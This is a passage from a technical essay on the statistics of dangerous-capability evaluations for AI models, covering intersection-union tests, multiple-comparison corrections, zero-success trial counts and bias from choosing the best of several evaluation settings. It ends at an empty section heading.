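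Generic drugs are an even closer parallel, because their makers have to show that a difference is absent, meaning that the generic delivers neither much less nor much more of the drug than the original. In *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, Berger and Hsu (1996) used intersection-union tests to simplify and unify the statistics of that problem.

In *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, the economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) argue that the rule is too strict. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent endpoints, two tests at the FDA's 2.5% level would both succeed by luck only 0.06% of the time, far below the 2.5% the regulator accepts. They calculate that each test could run at about 15.8% instead, which would give a drug that works a much better chance of passing both. They add that the right level depends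 on how closely the tests are related.

This adjustment would be dangerous for capability thresholds. With eight independent tests and an overall limit of 5%, the same calculation allows each test an error rate of 69%. The overall error rate stays at 5% if the model is exactly on all eight thresholds. But if it is on one threshold and far below the other seven, the developer will wrongly release it about 69% of the time. The tests are surely meant to catch models that are dangerous in one area and harmless in the rest. The FDA likewise refuses to let companies raise the significance level for each endpoint, even to 6% or 7%.

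### More ways to fail a safe model

An intersection-union test needs no correction, but it has less power than each of the individual tests. Suppose a model is safely below all eight thresholds and each clearing test has a 90% chance of showing this. If the tests are independent, the chance that all eight will do so is only 0.9^8, or 43%. A model at −2.5 on every threshold, where each test has about 80% power, would pass all eight 17% of the time. An unnecessary Bonferroni correction would reduce that to 0.4%.

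Each test needs about 97% power to give an 80% chance of clearing this model on all eight thresholds. That takes roughly twice as many tasks per threshold as a single test with 80% power. The FDA similarly suggests about 90% power for each of two independent endpoints to keep an 80% chance of success on both.

The same reasoning applies within a single threshold. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold has two conditions, and a model crosses it by meeting either one. Evaluators have to rule out both to clear the model, so they can test each at 5% without a correction.

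Evaluators would, however, need a correction if any one of several tests could clear a model. Under Anthropic's approach to CB-2, a poor result on either the automated tests or the expert review could be enough to clear it. If both were clearing tests with 5% error rates, a model exactly on the threshold would have two chances to pass by mistake.

### A simulation of release gates

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated how often different release rules let a harmful update through. They studied ordinary performance regressions, not danger thresholds. A new model may be better on average but worse for one slice of its uses, such as one language or one group of customers. They want to replace the old model only if no slice has got worse by more than a set tolerance. A release that depends on several capability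 thresholds has the same form, with a crossed threshold corresponding to a slice that has worsened beyond the tolerance.

In the simulation, the new model scores either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than the old one on each test example, and the tolerance is an average drop of 0.02. The harmful model's average score drops by 0.022 on one slice and rises by 0.08 on every other slice. Zhang and colleagues gave each slice 512 examples and ran 20,000 trials for each number of slices. The table shows how often each rule would have allowed the release of the harmful model.

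| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every slice's measured average is within the tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No slice shows statistically significant harm (corrected alarm tests) | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every slice passes a clearing test at 5% (intersection-union test) | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Every slice passes a corrected clearing test | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

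The 92.7% miss rate is so high partly because the bad slice is only about 0.2 standard errors beyond the tolerance, which is too little for any alarm test at this significance level to catch often. The increase from 92.7% to 99.7% comes from the correction. With 32 slices, the tester raises an alarm only if a slice's p-value is at or below about 0.16%. Without the correction, the miss rate would have stayed at about 93%, because the 31 good slices are so far inside the tolerance that they almost never cause an alarm.

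Larger harms are easier to catch, but the two kinds of test still give very different results. In another example, Zhang and colleagues put a single slice 1.5 standard errors beyond the tolerance. Such a model passes an alarm test 56% of the time and a clearing test 0.08% of the time. Correcting the alarm test for eight slices would raise its pass rate to 84%.

The first rule in the table, which compares the measured average directly with the tolerance, is the closest to OpenAI's comparison of biology scores with cut-offs. That rule allowed the harmful model to be released about 41% of the time. OpenAI's error rate could be quite different, because it considers several tests and other evidence before deciding.

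Clearing tests also blocked many good updates. When the new model was slightly better than the old one on every slice, by an average of 0.01, the intersection-union test released it in 96% of trials with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With corrected clearing tests, the figures were 96%, 16% and zero. When Zhang and colleagues then used 2,048 examples per slice, the intersection-union test released the good model in nearly every trial, even with 32 slices.

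Correlation between slices reduced the loss of power. The good model's release rate rose from 24% to 63% when half of the test positions in all 32 slices shared their random variation, and to 96% when all of them did. The harmful model's release rate stayed below 3% throughout, consistent with the proof.

Their small test on real data was less encouraging. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried ten times to certify an updated version, using a cautious method that works for any score with a known range. All ten attempts failed, including some in which the update had improved average accuracy. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples, so the margin of error was about 41 percentage points, while the tolerance was 3. They estimate that shrinking the margin to 3 points would take about 6,658 examples per digit. A less cautious method could work with fewer, but the simulation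 does not show that developers can run large enough clearing tests for real dangerous abilities.

### When each threshold has its own safeguard

Most safety frameworks attach separate consequences to each threshold, so a developer like the one in the running example makes eight decisions at every release instead of a single all-or-nothing one. The intersection-union proof no longer covers these decisions together, because it assumed that the developer would withhold every clearance if one test failed. Here, the developer can clear the model on biology and go without the biological safeguards even if the cyber test fails.

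Each separate decision keeps its own 5% error rate, as *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) confirms, but the chance of at least one error across the set can be higher. For clearing tests, that chance depends on how many thresholds the model has crossed and by how much. A model exactly on one threshold and well below the rest has a 5% chance of a missed crossing. If the tests are independent, the chance rises to about 10% for a model on two thresholds, 19% for four (the believable bad case in the running example) and 34% for eight (the theoretical worst case). Thresholds that the model has clearly crossed add almost nothing to the chance, because a clearing test hardly ever misses them.

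To keep the chance of any missed crossing below 5%, the developer has to correct its clearing tests for multiple comparisons. As the earlier table shows, this lowers the chance of clearing a model at −2.5 from 80% to 50%.

A developer can make the correction less strict by counting decisions instead of tests. Suppose both thresholds in an area triggered the same safeguards, so that the developer could leave those safeguards off only after ruling out both crossings. There would then be four decisions, one for each area. The two tests within an area would form an intersection-union test, and each could run at 1.25%. The chance of wrongly leaving off one area's safeguards would be at most 1.25%, so the chance of doing so in any of the four areas would be at most 5%.

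Whether a developer needs the overall limit depends on what it wants to promise. Niehaus and colleagues point out that regulators who approve a drug for women do not need proof that it works for men, so treating the two approvals as one decision makes little sense. They also note that the FDA is almost certain to make at least one statistical error over all its decisions, and that it would almost never approve a new treatment if it tried to avoid every error.

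The argument for separate 5% limits is therefore reasonable if each safeguard protects against its own danger and the developer is willing to accept a 5% risk for each one. It does not support a claim such as "this model has every safeguard that it needs", which covers all the decisions together. A developer that wants to make that claim with 95% confidence needs the correction. The consequences of the two kinds of mistake also affect the choice, and they may differ between thresholds.

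### How many failures make an absence?

The scores discussed so far have been percentages near the threshold. For some dangerous abilities, evaluators instead give the model a hard task many times and hope it never succeeds. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML workshop, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out when zero successes can support a claim that the ability is absent.

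Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that evaluators easily produce evidence that a model can do something, but seldom produce rigorous evidence that it can't do it at a rate that matters for policy. They propose a clearing test, in which evaluators set a limit p₀ on the success rate, presume that the true rate is at least p₀, and check whether k successes in n independent trials are few enough to reject that presumption. When they applied the test to published data, they found that several widely cited negative evaluations were underpowered for the claims made from them. The models may still have lacked the abilities, but the evaluations were too weak to show it.

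The calculation is easiest when there are no successes. Suppose the limit is a 5% success rate. A model that succeeds exactly 5% of the time fails n times in a row with probability 0.95^n. That probability is 5.1% after 58 trials and 4.8% after 59, so evaluators need 59 straight failures to rule out a 5% success rate at the 5% significance level. If they divide the significance level by eight to correct for eight thresholds, they need 99 straight failures for each, which raises the total from 472 trials to 792.

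*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the same result as an upper bound. After n trials with no successes, the bound on the success rate is 1 − α^(1/n). With 59 trials and α at 5%, the bound is 4.95%.

The number of trials each test needs grows much more slowly than the number of tests. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) gives an example from another field. The limit on the system's error rate is 10%, and a separate 10% error rate for the testing is divided among the tests. With eight groups of cases, each test requires 42 trials without an error. With 160 combinations of group and setting, each requires about 70, or about two-thirds more trials for twenty times as many tests.

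But a rule that allows no successes often fails safe models. A model that succeeds 1% of the time is well below the 5% limit, but it gets through 59 trials without a success only 55% of the time. Evaluators can allow one or two successes if they run more trials:

| Successes allowed | Trials needed at the 5% level | Chance of clearing a model that succeeds 1% of the time | Trials needed at the 0.625% level | Chance of clearing the same model |
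|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 99 | 37% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 141 | 59% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 177 | 74% |

This matters even more when a release depends on all eight thresholds. A model with a 1% success rate in every area would pass all eight of the 59-trial tests less than 1% of the time, if the results are independent. With 208 trials per threshold and up to five successes allowed, it would pass all eight about 86% of the time. The larger tests take 1,664 trials in total instead of 472, and each trial might involve hours of computing or an expert's time.

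Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version of the test, in which evaluators check the evidence after each trial and can stop early. They report that this version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. It uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

In this example, the evaluators compare a success rate of 5% with one of 1% and keep a running total. Each failure adds ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.041, because failures are slightly more likely at the lower rate. Each success subtracts ln 5, or about 1.61. The evaluators clear the model if the total reaches ln 20, about 3, and stop without clearing it if the total falls to a lower limit set in advance. With no successes, they can clear the model after 73 trials. One success adds about 40 trials, if it doesn't push the total below the lower limit. A team that had planned 124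 trials could stop much earlier if the model kept failing. The team has to choose the sequential rule at the start, because repeatedly checking the results of an ordinary test and stopping when they look favorable raises its error rate.

The paper includes Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several abilities at once (Simes is less strict and uses all the p-values together). These help evaluators who want to state which abilities are absent. If they only want to claim that every ability on the list is absent, they can use the intersection-union test, which needs no correction.

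The 5% limit needs a justification. Someone who misuses a model can try again, and a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59. If the attacker can retry freely and recognise a success, 5% is a very generous limit. It makes more sense if each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work.

A clearing test also applies only to the prompts, tools and effort that the evaluators used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations establish lower bounds on ability. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but real-world use may bring out significantly more ability than a controlled test did. A statistical upper bound accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for ability that the test failed to bring out.

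The gap matters most near a threshold. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a template for arguing that a system is too weak to be dangerous. It considers the template good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. In the 400-task example, a model that scores 44% passes the clearing test, but prompting that added six points would bring it to the 50% threshold. A developer that expects users to find such improvements can subtract an allowance from the threshold before testing. An allowance of ten points would lower the threshold to 40%, and the model would have to score below about 36% to pass.

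Better elicitation, meaning more skilful attempts to draw out what a model can do, may help more than extra trials. Kaur compares ordinary prompts with a skilled testing campaign, using made-up success rates. The ordinary prompts produce harmful output 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model and 0.05% of the time from an acceptable one. The skilled campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful output. The advantage comes from the difference between the campaign's two success rates. If it also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failures in a row would be weaker evidence than one failure at the original rates.

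## Correcting across the thresholds of one release

A developer that wants 95% confidence in all eight of its determinations together can use one of several statistical correction procedures. Some are stricter than others, and some work only if the test results are related in certain ways.

All of them start from p-values. Suppose the eight checks at one release gave these, from smallest to largest:

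0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.018, 0.041, 0.12, 0.35, 0.62

With no correction, the developer would reject the five presumptions whose p-values are below 5%.

### Bonferroni and Holm

With eight checks, the Bonferroni correction sets the limit for each p-value at 5%/8, or 0.00625, so the developer rejects two presumptions.

Each true presumption has at most a 0.625% chance of wrongful rejection, and there are at most eight of them, so the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one is at most 8 × 0.625%, or 5%. This holds however the tests depend on one another. If they are independent, the developer can raise the limit to 1 − 0.95^(1/8), or 0.639%, which makes almost no difference.

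Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, used the same inequality to get a more powerful procedure:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5%/8. If it is larger than that, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise reject that presumption and compare the next p-value with 5%/7, the one after with 5%/6, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and keep that presumption and all the remaining ones.

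In the example, 0.001 is below 0.00625, 0.004 is below 0.00714, and 0.008 is below 0.00833. But 0.018 is above the next limit, 0.01, so the developer stops after three rejections.

The 5% guarantee still holds when the limit is loosened after each success. Suppose k of the eight presumptions are true. Until the developer mistakenly rejects a true one, all k are still on the list, so the limit is at most 5%/k. The first mistake therefore requires one of those k to have a p-value of 5%/k or less. The chance of that is at most k times 5%/k, which is 5%.

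Holm's procedure never rejects fewer presumptions than Bonferroni, and Holm argued that it should replace Bonferroni wherever Bonferroni is used. Its advantage depends on how many presumptions are obviously false. In Holm's example of ten independent tests, four have no effect, four have a huge effect and two have a moderate effect. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects with probability 0.439 and Holm's procedure with probability 0.565, because Holm's procedure usually rejects the presumptions in the four tests with huge effects first and then divides the 5% among the remaining six.

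The improvement does not extend to confidence bounds. A developer that wants to publish a bound for every score, with 95% confidence that all eight bounds hold, still has to use the Bonferroni limit.

Software often reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 5%. For Holm's method, it multiplies each p-value by the number of presumptions still on the list and, if the previous adjusted value is larger, uses that instead. The eight p-values become 0.008, 0.028, 0.048, 0.09, 0.164, 0.36, 0.70 and 0.70.

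In *evalci*, a paper about a software library for comparing language models, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's procedure to nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU benchmark. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. One was the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which would have been significant without correction (p ≈ 0.03). Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs of models, although the paper highlights only eight, because the ranking implies a comparison between every pair. Likewise, a developer releasing a model has to correct for every check it made in the family, including any it leaves out of the system card.

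### Hochberg

Hochberg (1988), in *A Sharper Bonferroni Procedure for Multiple Tests of Significance*, kept Holm's limits but started from the other end:

1. Compare the largest p-value with 5%. If it is at or below that, reject everything.
2. Otherwise keep that presumption and compare the next largest p-value with 5%/2, then the next with 5%/3, and so on.
3. At the first p-value at or below its limit, reject that presumption and all those with smaller p-values.

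In the example, the five largest p-values fail and 0.008 passes, so the developer again rejects three. But the two procedures can give very different results. If a developer had only two checks, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm's procedure would reject neither, because 0.03 is above 2.5%. Hochberg's would reject both, because 0.04 is below 5%.

The extra power depends on an assumption about how the p-values are related. Hochberg built the procedure on a test by Simes, who proved that the test keeps its error rate when the p-values are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) report in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that the error rate generally stays at or below the nominal level when the tests are positively related. It rises slightly above that level when two normally distributed results are negatively correlated. The worst possible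 dependence would raise a 5% error rate to 13.6% with eight tests, but they regard that case as bizarre and rare in practice.

Hochberg's procedure is therefore reasonable for thresholds in different areas, where the errors should be close to independent. A developer that does not want to defend this assumption can use Holm's procedure.

### Using the correlation between tests

Bonferroni and Holm guard against every kind of dependence, so they are stricter than necessary when results tend to rise and fall together. A resampling method estimates the correlation from the data and sets the cut-off accordingly. For threshold checks, one version works like this:

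1. Shift the scores on each test so that the model appears to be exactly on the threshold.
2. Draw a new sample of tasks at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and keep all the results for a given task together.
3. Recompute how many standard errors each score is above its threshold (below it, for clearing tests), and record the largest of the eight values.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The cut-off is the value that the largest result exceeds 5% of the time.

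Like Holm's method, a stepwise version repeats the procedure without the presumptions it has already rejected. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested two well-known methods from this family. Westfall and Young's (1993) shuffles results instead of redrawing tasks, and Romano and Wolf's (2005) is stepwise. The guarantee is usually approximate because the method estimates the correlation from a limited sample.

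How much a developer gains by using the correlation between tests depends on how strong it is. With eight independent tests, the cut-off is 2.49 standard errors, almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.50. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the cut-off falls to about 2.38, and an alarm test would then miss a model at +2.5 standard errors about 45% of the time instead of 50%. Holm reports a similar difference for nine treatments compared with one control group. The cut-off there is 2.54 if the tester uses the correlation and 2.71 with Bonferroni.

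So resampling won't help much with thresholds in different areas. It's more useful when several checks use the same tasks. To resample, the tester also needs the result on every task, not just the eight p-values.

### Limiting the share of mistakes

The procedures so far control the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the expected share of wrong rejections among all rejections instead, counting the share as zero when there are none. Their procedure has the same form as Hochberg's, with looser limits:

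1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them.
2. Give each p-value a limit of 5% times its number, divided by eight.
3. Starting from the largest, find the first p-value at or below its limit.
4. Reject that presumption and all those with smaller p-values.

The fourth p-value, 0.018, is below its limit of 0.025, so the developer rejects four.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that this works for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to a form of positive dependence, which covers normally distributed results with no negative correlations. For any other dependence, they divide the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8, or about 2.72, before applying the same steps. This lowers all the limits, so the developer rejects only two hypotheses.

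| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm and Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0023 |
| 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
| 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 0.0069 |
| 0.018 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
| 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 0.0115 |
| 0.12 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
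| 0.35 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.0161 |
| 0.62 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |

With eight tests, the Benjamini-Yekutieli limits are lower than Holm's in every row. Holm's procedure is also valid under any dependence between the tests and gives a stronger guarantee, so a developer with eight thresholds has little reason to use Benjamini-Yekutieli.

### The same p-values under two presumptions

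Each rejection switches safeguards on if the eight p-values come from alarm tests, but lets the developer leave safeguards off if they come from clearing tests.

| Procedure | What it holds to 5% | Dependence allowed | Rejections | Thresholds with safeguards, alarm tests | Thresholds with safeguards, clearing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Error rate of each check | Any | 5 | 5 | 3 |
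| Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate | Any | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Holm | Family-wise error rate | Any | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Hochberg | Family-wise error rate | Independent, and in most cases positive | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | Independent, or positive in the sense above | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Any | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The Bonferroni correction cuts the number of thresholds with safeguards from five to two if the tests are alarm tests, but raises it from three to six if they are clearing tests.

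The last two columns describe different models. For a single score with normally distributed error, the alarm and clearing p-values add up to 1, so a score with an alarm p-value of 0.001 has a clearing p-value of 0.999. The model in the alarm column scored above seven of the eight thresholds, and the model in the clearing column scored below seven of them.

### What the correction costs

Take again the clearly crossed model, at +2.5 on a threshold, and an alarm test with 400 tasks.

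| Bonferroni correction over | Cut-off, in standard errors | Clear crossing missed | Tasks needed to get back to 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 check (none) | 1.64 | 20% | about 400 |
| 8 checks (one release) | 2.50 | 50% | about 710 |
| 48 checks (one year) | 3.08 | 72% | about 980 |

A developer that corrected its alarm tests over a whole year without adding tasks would therefore miss nearly three out of four clear crossings. It could recover the lost power by using about two and a half times as many tasks. That may be affordable for multiple-choice questions, but much less so for laboratory trials or expert panels.

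Holm's procedure recovers only a little of the power lost to Bonferroni. Suppose the model has clearly crossed three thresholds and is far below the other five. The chance of detecting all three crossings is about 52% without correction, 13% with Bonferroni and 16% with Holm. Holm's procedure gains most when some presumptions are so obviously false that they are rejected immediately, and +2.5 is not far enough above a threshold for that.

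Evaluators can lose power in the same way without correcting for multiple comparisons, if they use a stricter error rate from the start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the error rate for novel causal claims at 0.5% instead of 5%. These trials measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. If a developer ran one for each of eight thresholds, presuming each time that the model gives no dangerous amount of help, the chance of any false alarm would be at most 4% without further correction. But each trial would miss a model at +2.5 about 53% of the time. The stricter level suits a scientific journal, where the main worry is publishing an effect that isn't real, but missing a real effect may be worse when that effect is help with a weapon.

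### Testing ordered levels in sequence

Developers can avoid part of the cost because their thresholds come in ordered levels. A model that has crossed the higher level in an area has also crossed the lower one. For clearing tests, the developer can use a fixed sequence in each area:

1. Test the higher level at 5%. If the test can't rule out a crossing, stop and treat the model as having crossed both levels.
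2. If it can, clear the higher level and then test the lower level, also at the full 5%.

The developer runs up to two tests, yet the chance of any missed crossing in the area is still at most 5%. There are three cases to check:

- If the model has crossed both levels, the developer can make a mistake only by first wrongly clearing the higher level, because otherwise it stops. That happens at most 5% of the time.
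- If the model has crossed only the lower level, clearing the higher one is correct. The only possible mistake is to clear the lower level, and that test makes this mistake at most 5% of the time.
- If the model has crossed neither level, there is no crossing to miss.

The model is in one of these cases, so the limit is 5% without any correction, no matter how the two tests depend on each other.

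The result also follows from closed testing, a general method that Hommel (1988) used to derive Holm's procedure. In closed testing, the tester may reject a presumption only after rejecting every combination of presumptions that includes it, each at the full 5%. Here the only combination is that the model has crossed both levels, which is the same as having crossed the higher one. So the developer needs to test only the higher level before testing the lower.

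The developer has to fix the order of the tests before it sees any results. If it looked at both p-values and started with the smaller one, a model past both levels would have two chances to be wrongly cleared.

With four areas, the developer can run each sequence at 1.25% and keep the chance of any missed crossing at the release below 5%, so the eight thresholds need only the correction for four. The cut-off falls from 2.50 to 2.24 standard errors. If a model's true score is 2.5 standard errors below a threshold, a single test now clears it about 60% of the time instead of 50%. The fixed sequence works even if each level in an area has its own safeguards, whereas counting decisions instead of tests gave the same 1.25% only if both levels triggered the same ones.

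Suppose the eight p-values are from clearing tests in these areas:

| Area | Higher level | Lower level | Cleared at 1.25% per area | Cleared at 5% per area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.001 | 0.018 | Higher only | Both |
| Cyberattack | 0.004 | 0.12 | Higher only | Higher only |
| AI research | 0.008 | 0.041 | Higher only | Both |
| Manipulation | 0.35 | 0.62 | Neither | Neither |

At 1.25% per area, the developer clears three thresholds, the same three as with Holm's procedure. If the p-value for the higher AI research level had been 0.012, the developer would still have cleared that level with the fixed sequence, but not with Holm's procedure. If the developer needs only a separate 5% limit for each area, it clears five thresholds, as many as with no correction.

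A weak higher-level test can prevent a developer from clearing a safe model at the lower level, because the sequence tests the higher level first. This can't happen if both levels use the same score, since a score low enough to clear the lower level always clears the higher one too. But OpenAI uses different biological tests for High and Critical, and Anthropic relies mostly on experts for CB-2. If the two tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of clearing a safe model, the developer would clear the lower level only 64% of the time. Evaluators who use the sequence therefore need a powerful test for the higher level, even though most models should be far below it.

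For alarm tests the order is reversed. The developer first tries to show that the model has crossed the lower level, and tests the higher level only if that succeeds. The proof is the same, with false alarms in place of missed crossings.

### Does the false discovery rate fit?

Benjamini and Hochberg reasonably objected that researchers often don't need family-wise control. If a new drug beats the old one on ten measures and one of those findings is a fluke, the drug is probably still better. They thought family-wise control was important when a single wrong rejection would probably make the overall conclusion wrong.

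The claim that a model has every safeguard it needs is false if even one needed safeguard is missing. A developer that correctly clears seven thresholds and wrongly clears the eighth has released a dangerous model without the right protection. If it cleared 40 thresholds at once, it could expect two missed crossings and still meet a 5% limit on the false discovery rate. The rate also treats all errors as equally bad, so one wrong clearance in ten counts as 10% whether it concerns mildly persuasive text or a novel pathogen.

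When a developer clears only a few thresholds, the false discovery rate is a poor guide to whether those clearances are right. If the developer clears one threshold, the share of wrong clearances is either 0% or 100%. Suppose a model has crossed all eight thresholds. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the chance of clearing any of them to at most 5%, but any clearance is wrong. Benjamini and Hochberg considered controlling the share of wrong rejections only in cases with at least one rejection. They pointed out that this is impossible, because when every null hypothesis is true, as in this example, every rejection is wrong. A developer with a single clearance therefore can't tell the public that there is a 5% chance it is mistaken.

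More seriously, a developer can loosen the test by adding thresholds that are easy to clear. In the worked example, read as clearing tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't clear the threshold with a p-value of 0.041, which ranks fifth of eight, where the limit is 0.031. Suppose the developer adds nine thresholds that the model is obviously nowhere near, each with a p-value close to zero. The 0.041 then ranks fourteenth of seventeen, where the limit is 0.0412, so the developer clears that threshold without anyone having learned anything new about the danger. Holm's procedure would reject the nine easy presumptions first, then start on the original eight at 5%/8 as before, and clear the same three.

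The next table shows how padding affects the error rates for a model that is exactly at four thresholds, one in each area, and far below all the others. The tests are independent.

| Total thresholds | False discovery rate | At least one missed crossing, Benjamini-Hochberg | At least one missed crossing, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5% | 12% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 16% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 18% | 4.9% |

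As the developer adds easy thresholds, the false discovery rate falls from 2.5% to 0.2%, but the chance of missing a crossing rises from 12% to 18%, nearly as high as it would be with no correction.

The main example in Benjamini and Hochberg's paper, a trial of two heart attack treatments with fifteen comparisons, shows the same effect. Three findings, about allergic reactions and bleeding, pass under both Bonferroni and Hochberg's procedure. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a fourth also passes: that one treatment reduced deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095. Without the three comparisons on allergies and bleeding, the finding on deaths would have failed, because its limit would have fallen from 0.0133 to 0.0042. Benjamini and Hochberg present the extra finding as a benefit of their method, and it may well have been true. But strong evidence about allergies and bleeding lowered the standard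 of proof for a claim about deaths. In a safety assessment, strong evidence that a model can't manipulate people would lower the standard for claiming that it can't help build a weapon.

Controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense when evaluators screen dozens of tests to decide which results to examine more closely. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals for possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the next stage of research. Suppose evaluators run 60 independent alarm tests, and the model is clearly past the cut-off on 15 of them (at +2.5) and exactly at it on the other 45. On average, they would find about four of the 15 with Bonferroni, and seven or eight with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which would also give them about one false lead in every three such screenings. With no correction, they would find 12, along with about two false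 leads. If a closer look takes only a few hours of an expert's time, they may not want any correction at this stage.

Screening also removes much of the harm from padding, because the flagged results only start further work and don't settle anything. (Statisticians have versions of false discovery control for tests that arrive one after another, which matter for a series of releases.)

### How the corrections perform on small evaluations

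Arawjo built a software package called evalstats for analysing AI evaluations, and compared eleven strategies for handling multiple p-values to choose its default settings. The simulations covered families of 3 to 20 models, with every pair of models compared on the same 15 to 1,000 test items. Arawjo measured the family-wise error rate when all the models were equally good, and power as the chance of showing that the best model differed significantly from every other. These are some of the results for scores on a continuous scale, averaged over all sizes:

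| Correction | Family-wise error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Hochberg | 3.2% | 40.6% |
| Shaffer | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3.5% | 45.5% |

The methods that control the family-wise error rate differ in power by little more than two percentage points. Choosing a more powerful one is worthwhile because it has no drawback, but it won't make up for having too few tasks in an evaluation.

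The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the most powerful, and its error rate was 3.5% in runs where all the models were equal. When there are no real differences, any rejection is wrong, so the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate are the same. The procedure can make more errors when some models differ, and the 3.5% figure does not cover those cases. Arawjo includes the procedure for reference only.

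Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for evaluations with at least 30 items and Shaffer's procedure for smaller ones. Shaffer's procedure is a version of Holm's that uses the logical connections between comparisons. If model A performs the same as B, and B the same as C, then A must perform the same as C. Some combinations of true and false null hypotheses are therefore impossible, which allows looser significance cutoffs. Romano-Wolf became unreliable in very small samples, with a family-wise error rate of 7.8% on real pass-or-fail benchmark data with ten items.

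Arawjo also advises using Shaffer's procedure for all the comparisons, even in a larger sample, if any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. Dangerous capability tests often produce results like this, such as two passes in 100 attempts.

The recommendations do not carry over directly to capability thresholds. Arawjo compared models with one another on shared items, which creates the correlations that Romano-Wolf uses and the logical connections that Shaffer's procedure uses. Checks in different areas usually share no tasks. Levels within an area are logically connected, but the fixed sequence already uses that connection. A developer with eight thresholds and separate task sets is therefore left with Holm's procedure for alarm tests that need a correction, and a fixed sequence in each area for clearing tests.

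## Allowing for chosen snapshots, settings and reruns

The corrections for one release count each threshold once, but evaluators may check it on several snapshots and with several prompts, sets of tools and effort levels (how long the model may reason before answering). If they publish only one of the resulting scores, how they chose it affects the error rate.

### The best of ten settings

Suppose evaluators run the 400-task suite in ten settings and publish the highest score. The model's true score is 50% in every setting, exactly at the threshold. If the ten scores are independent, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 3.8 percentage points, above the true score. The chance that at least one of the ten sets off an alarm test at the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

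| Equally good settings tried | Average bias of the highest score, in standard errors | The same in points, with 400 tasks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 | 40% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.3 | 99% |

The lowest score is biased in the other direction. An evaluator who publishes the lowest score from ten settings has a 40% chance of clearing this model, even though the test supposedly misses only 5% of crossings.

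These are worst cases, because evaluators usually run every setting on the same tasks, so the random errors in the scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the bias for ten settings falls to about 1.1 standard errors and the chance of a false alarm to about 25%. The bias also shrinks when one setting really is better. If the model's true score is 55% in one setting and 45% in the other nine, the better setting will nearly always score highest, and its score will have almost no bias.

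### When the highest score is the right one

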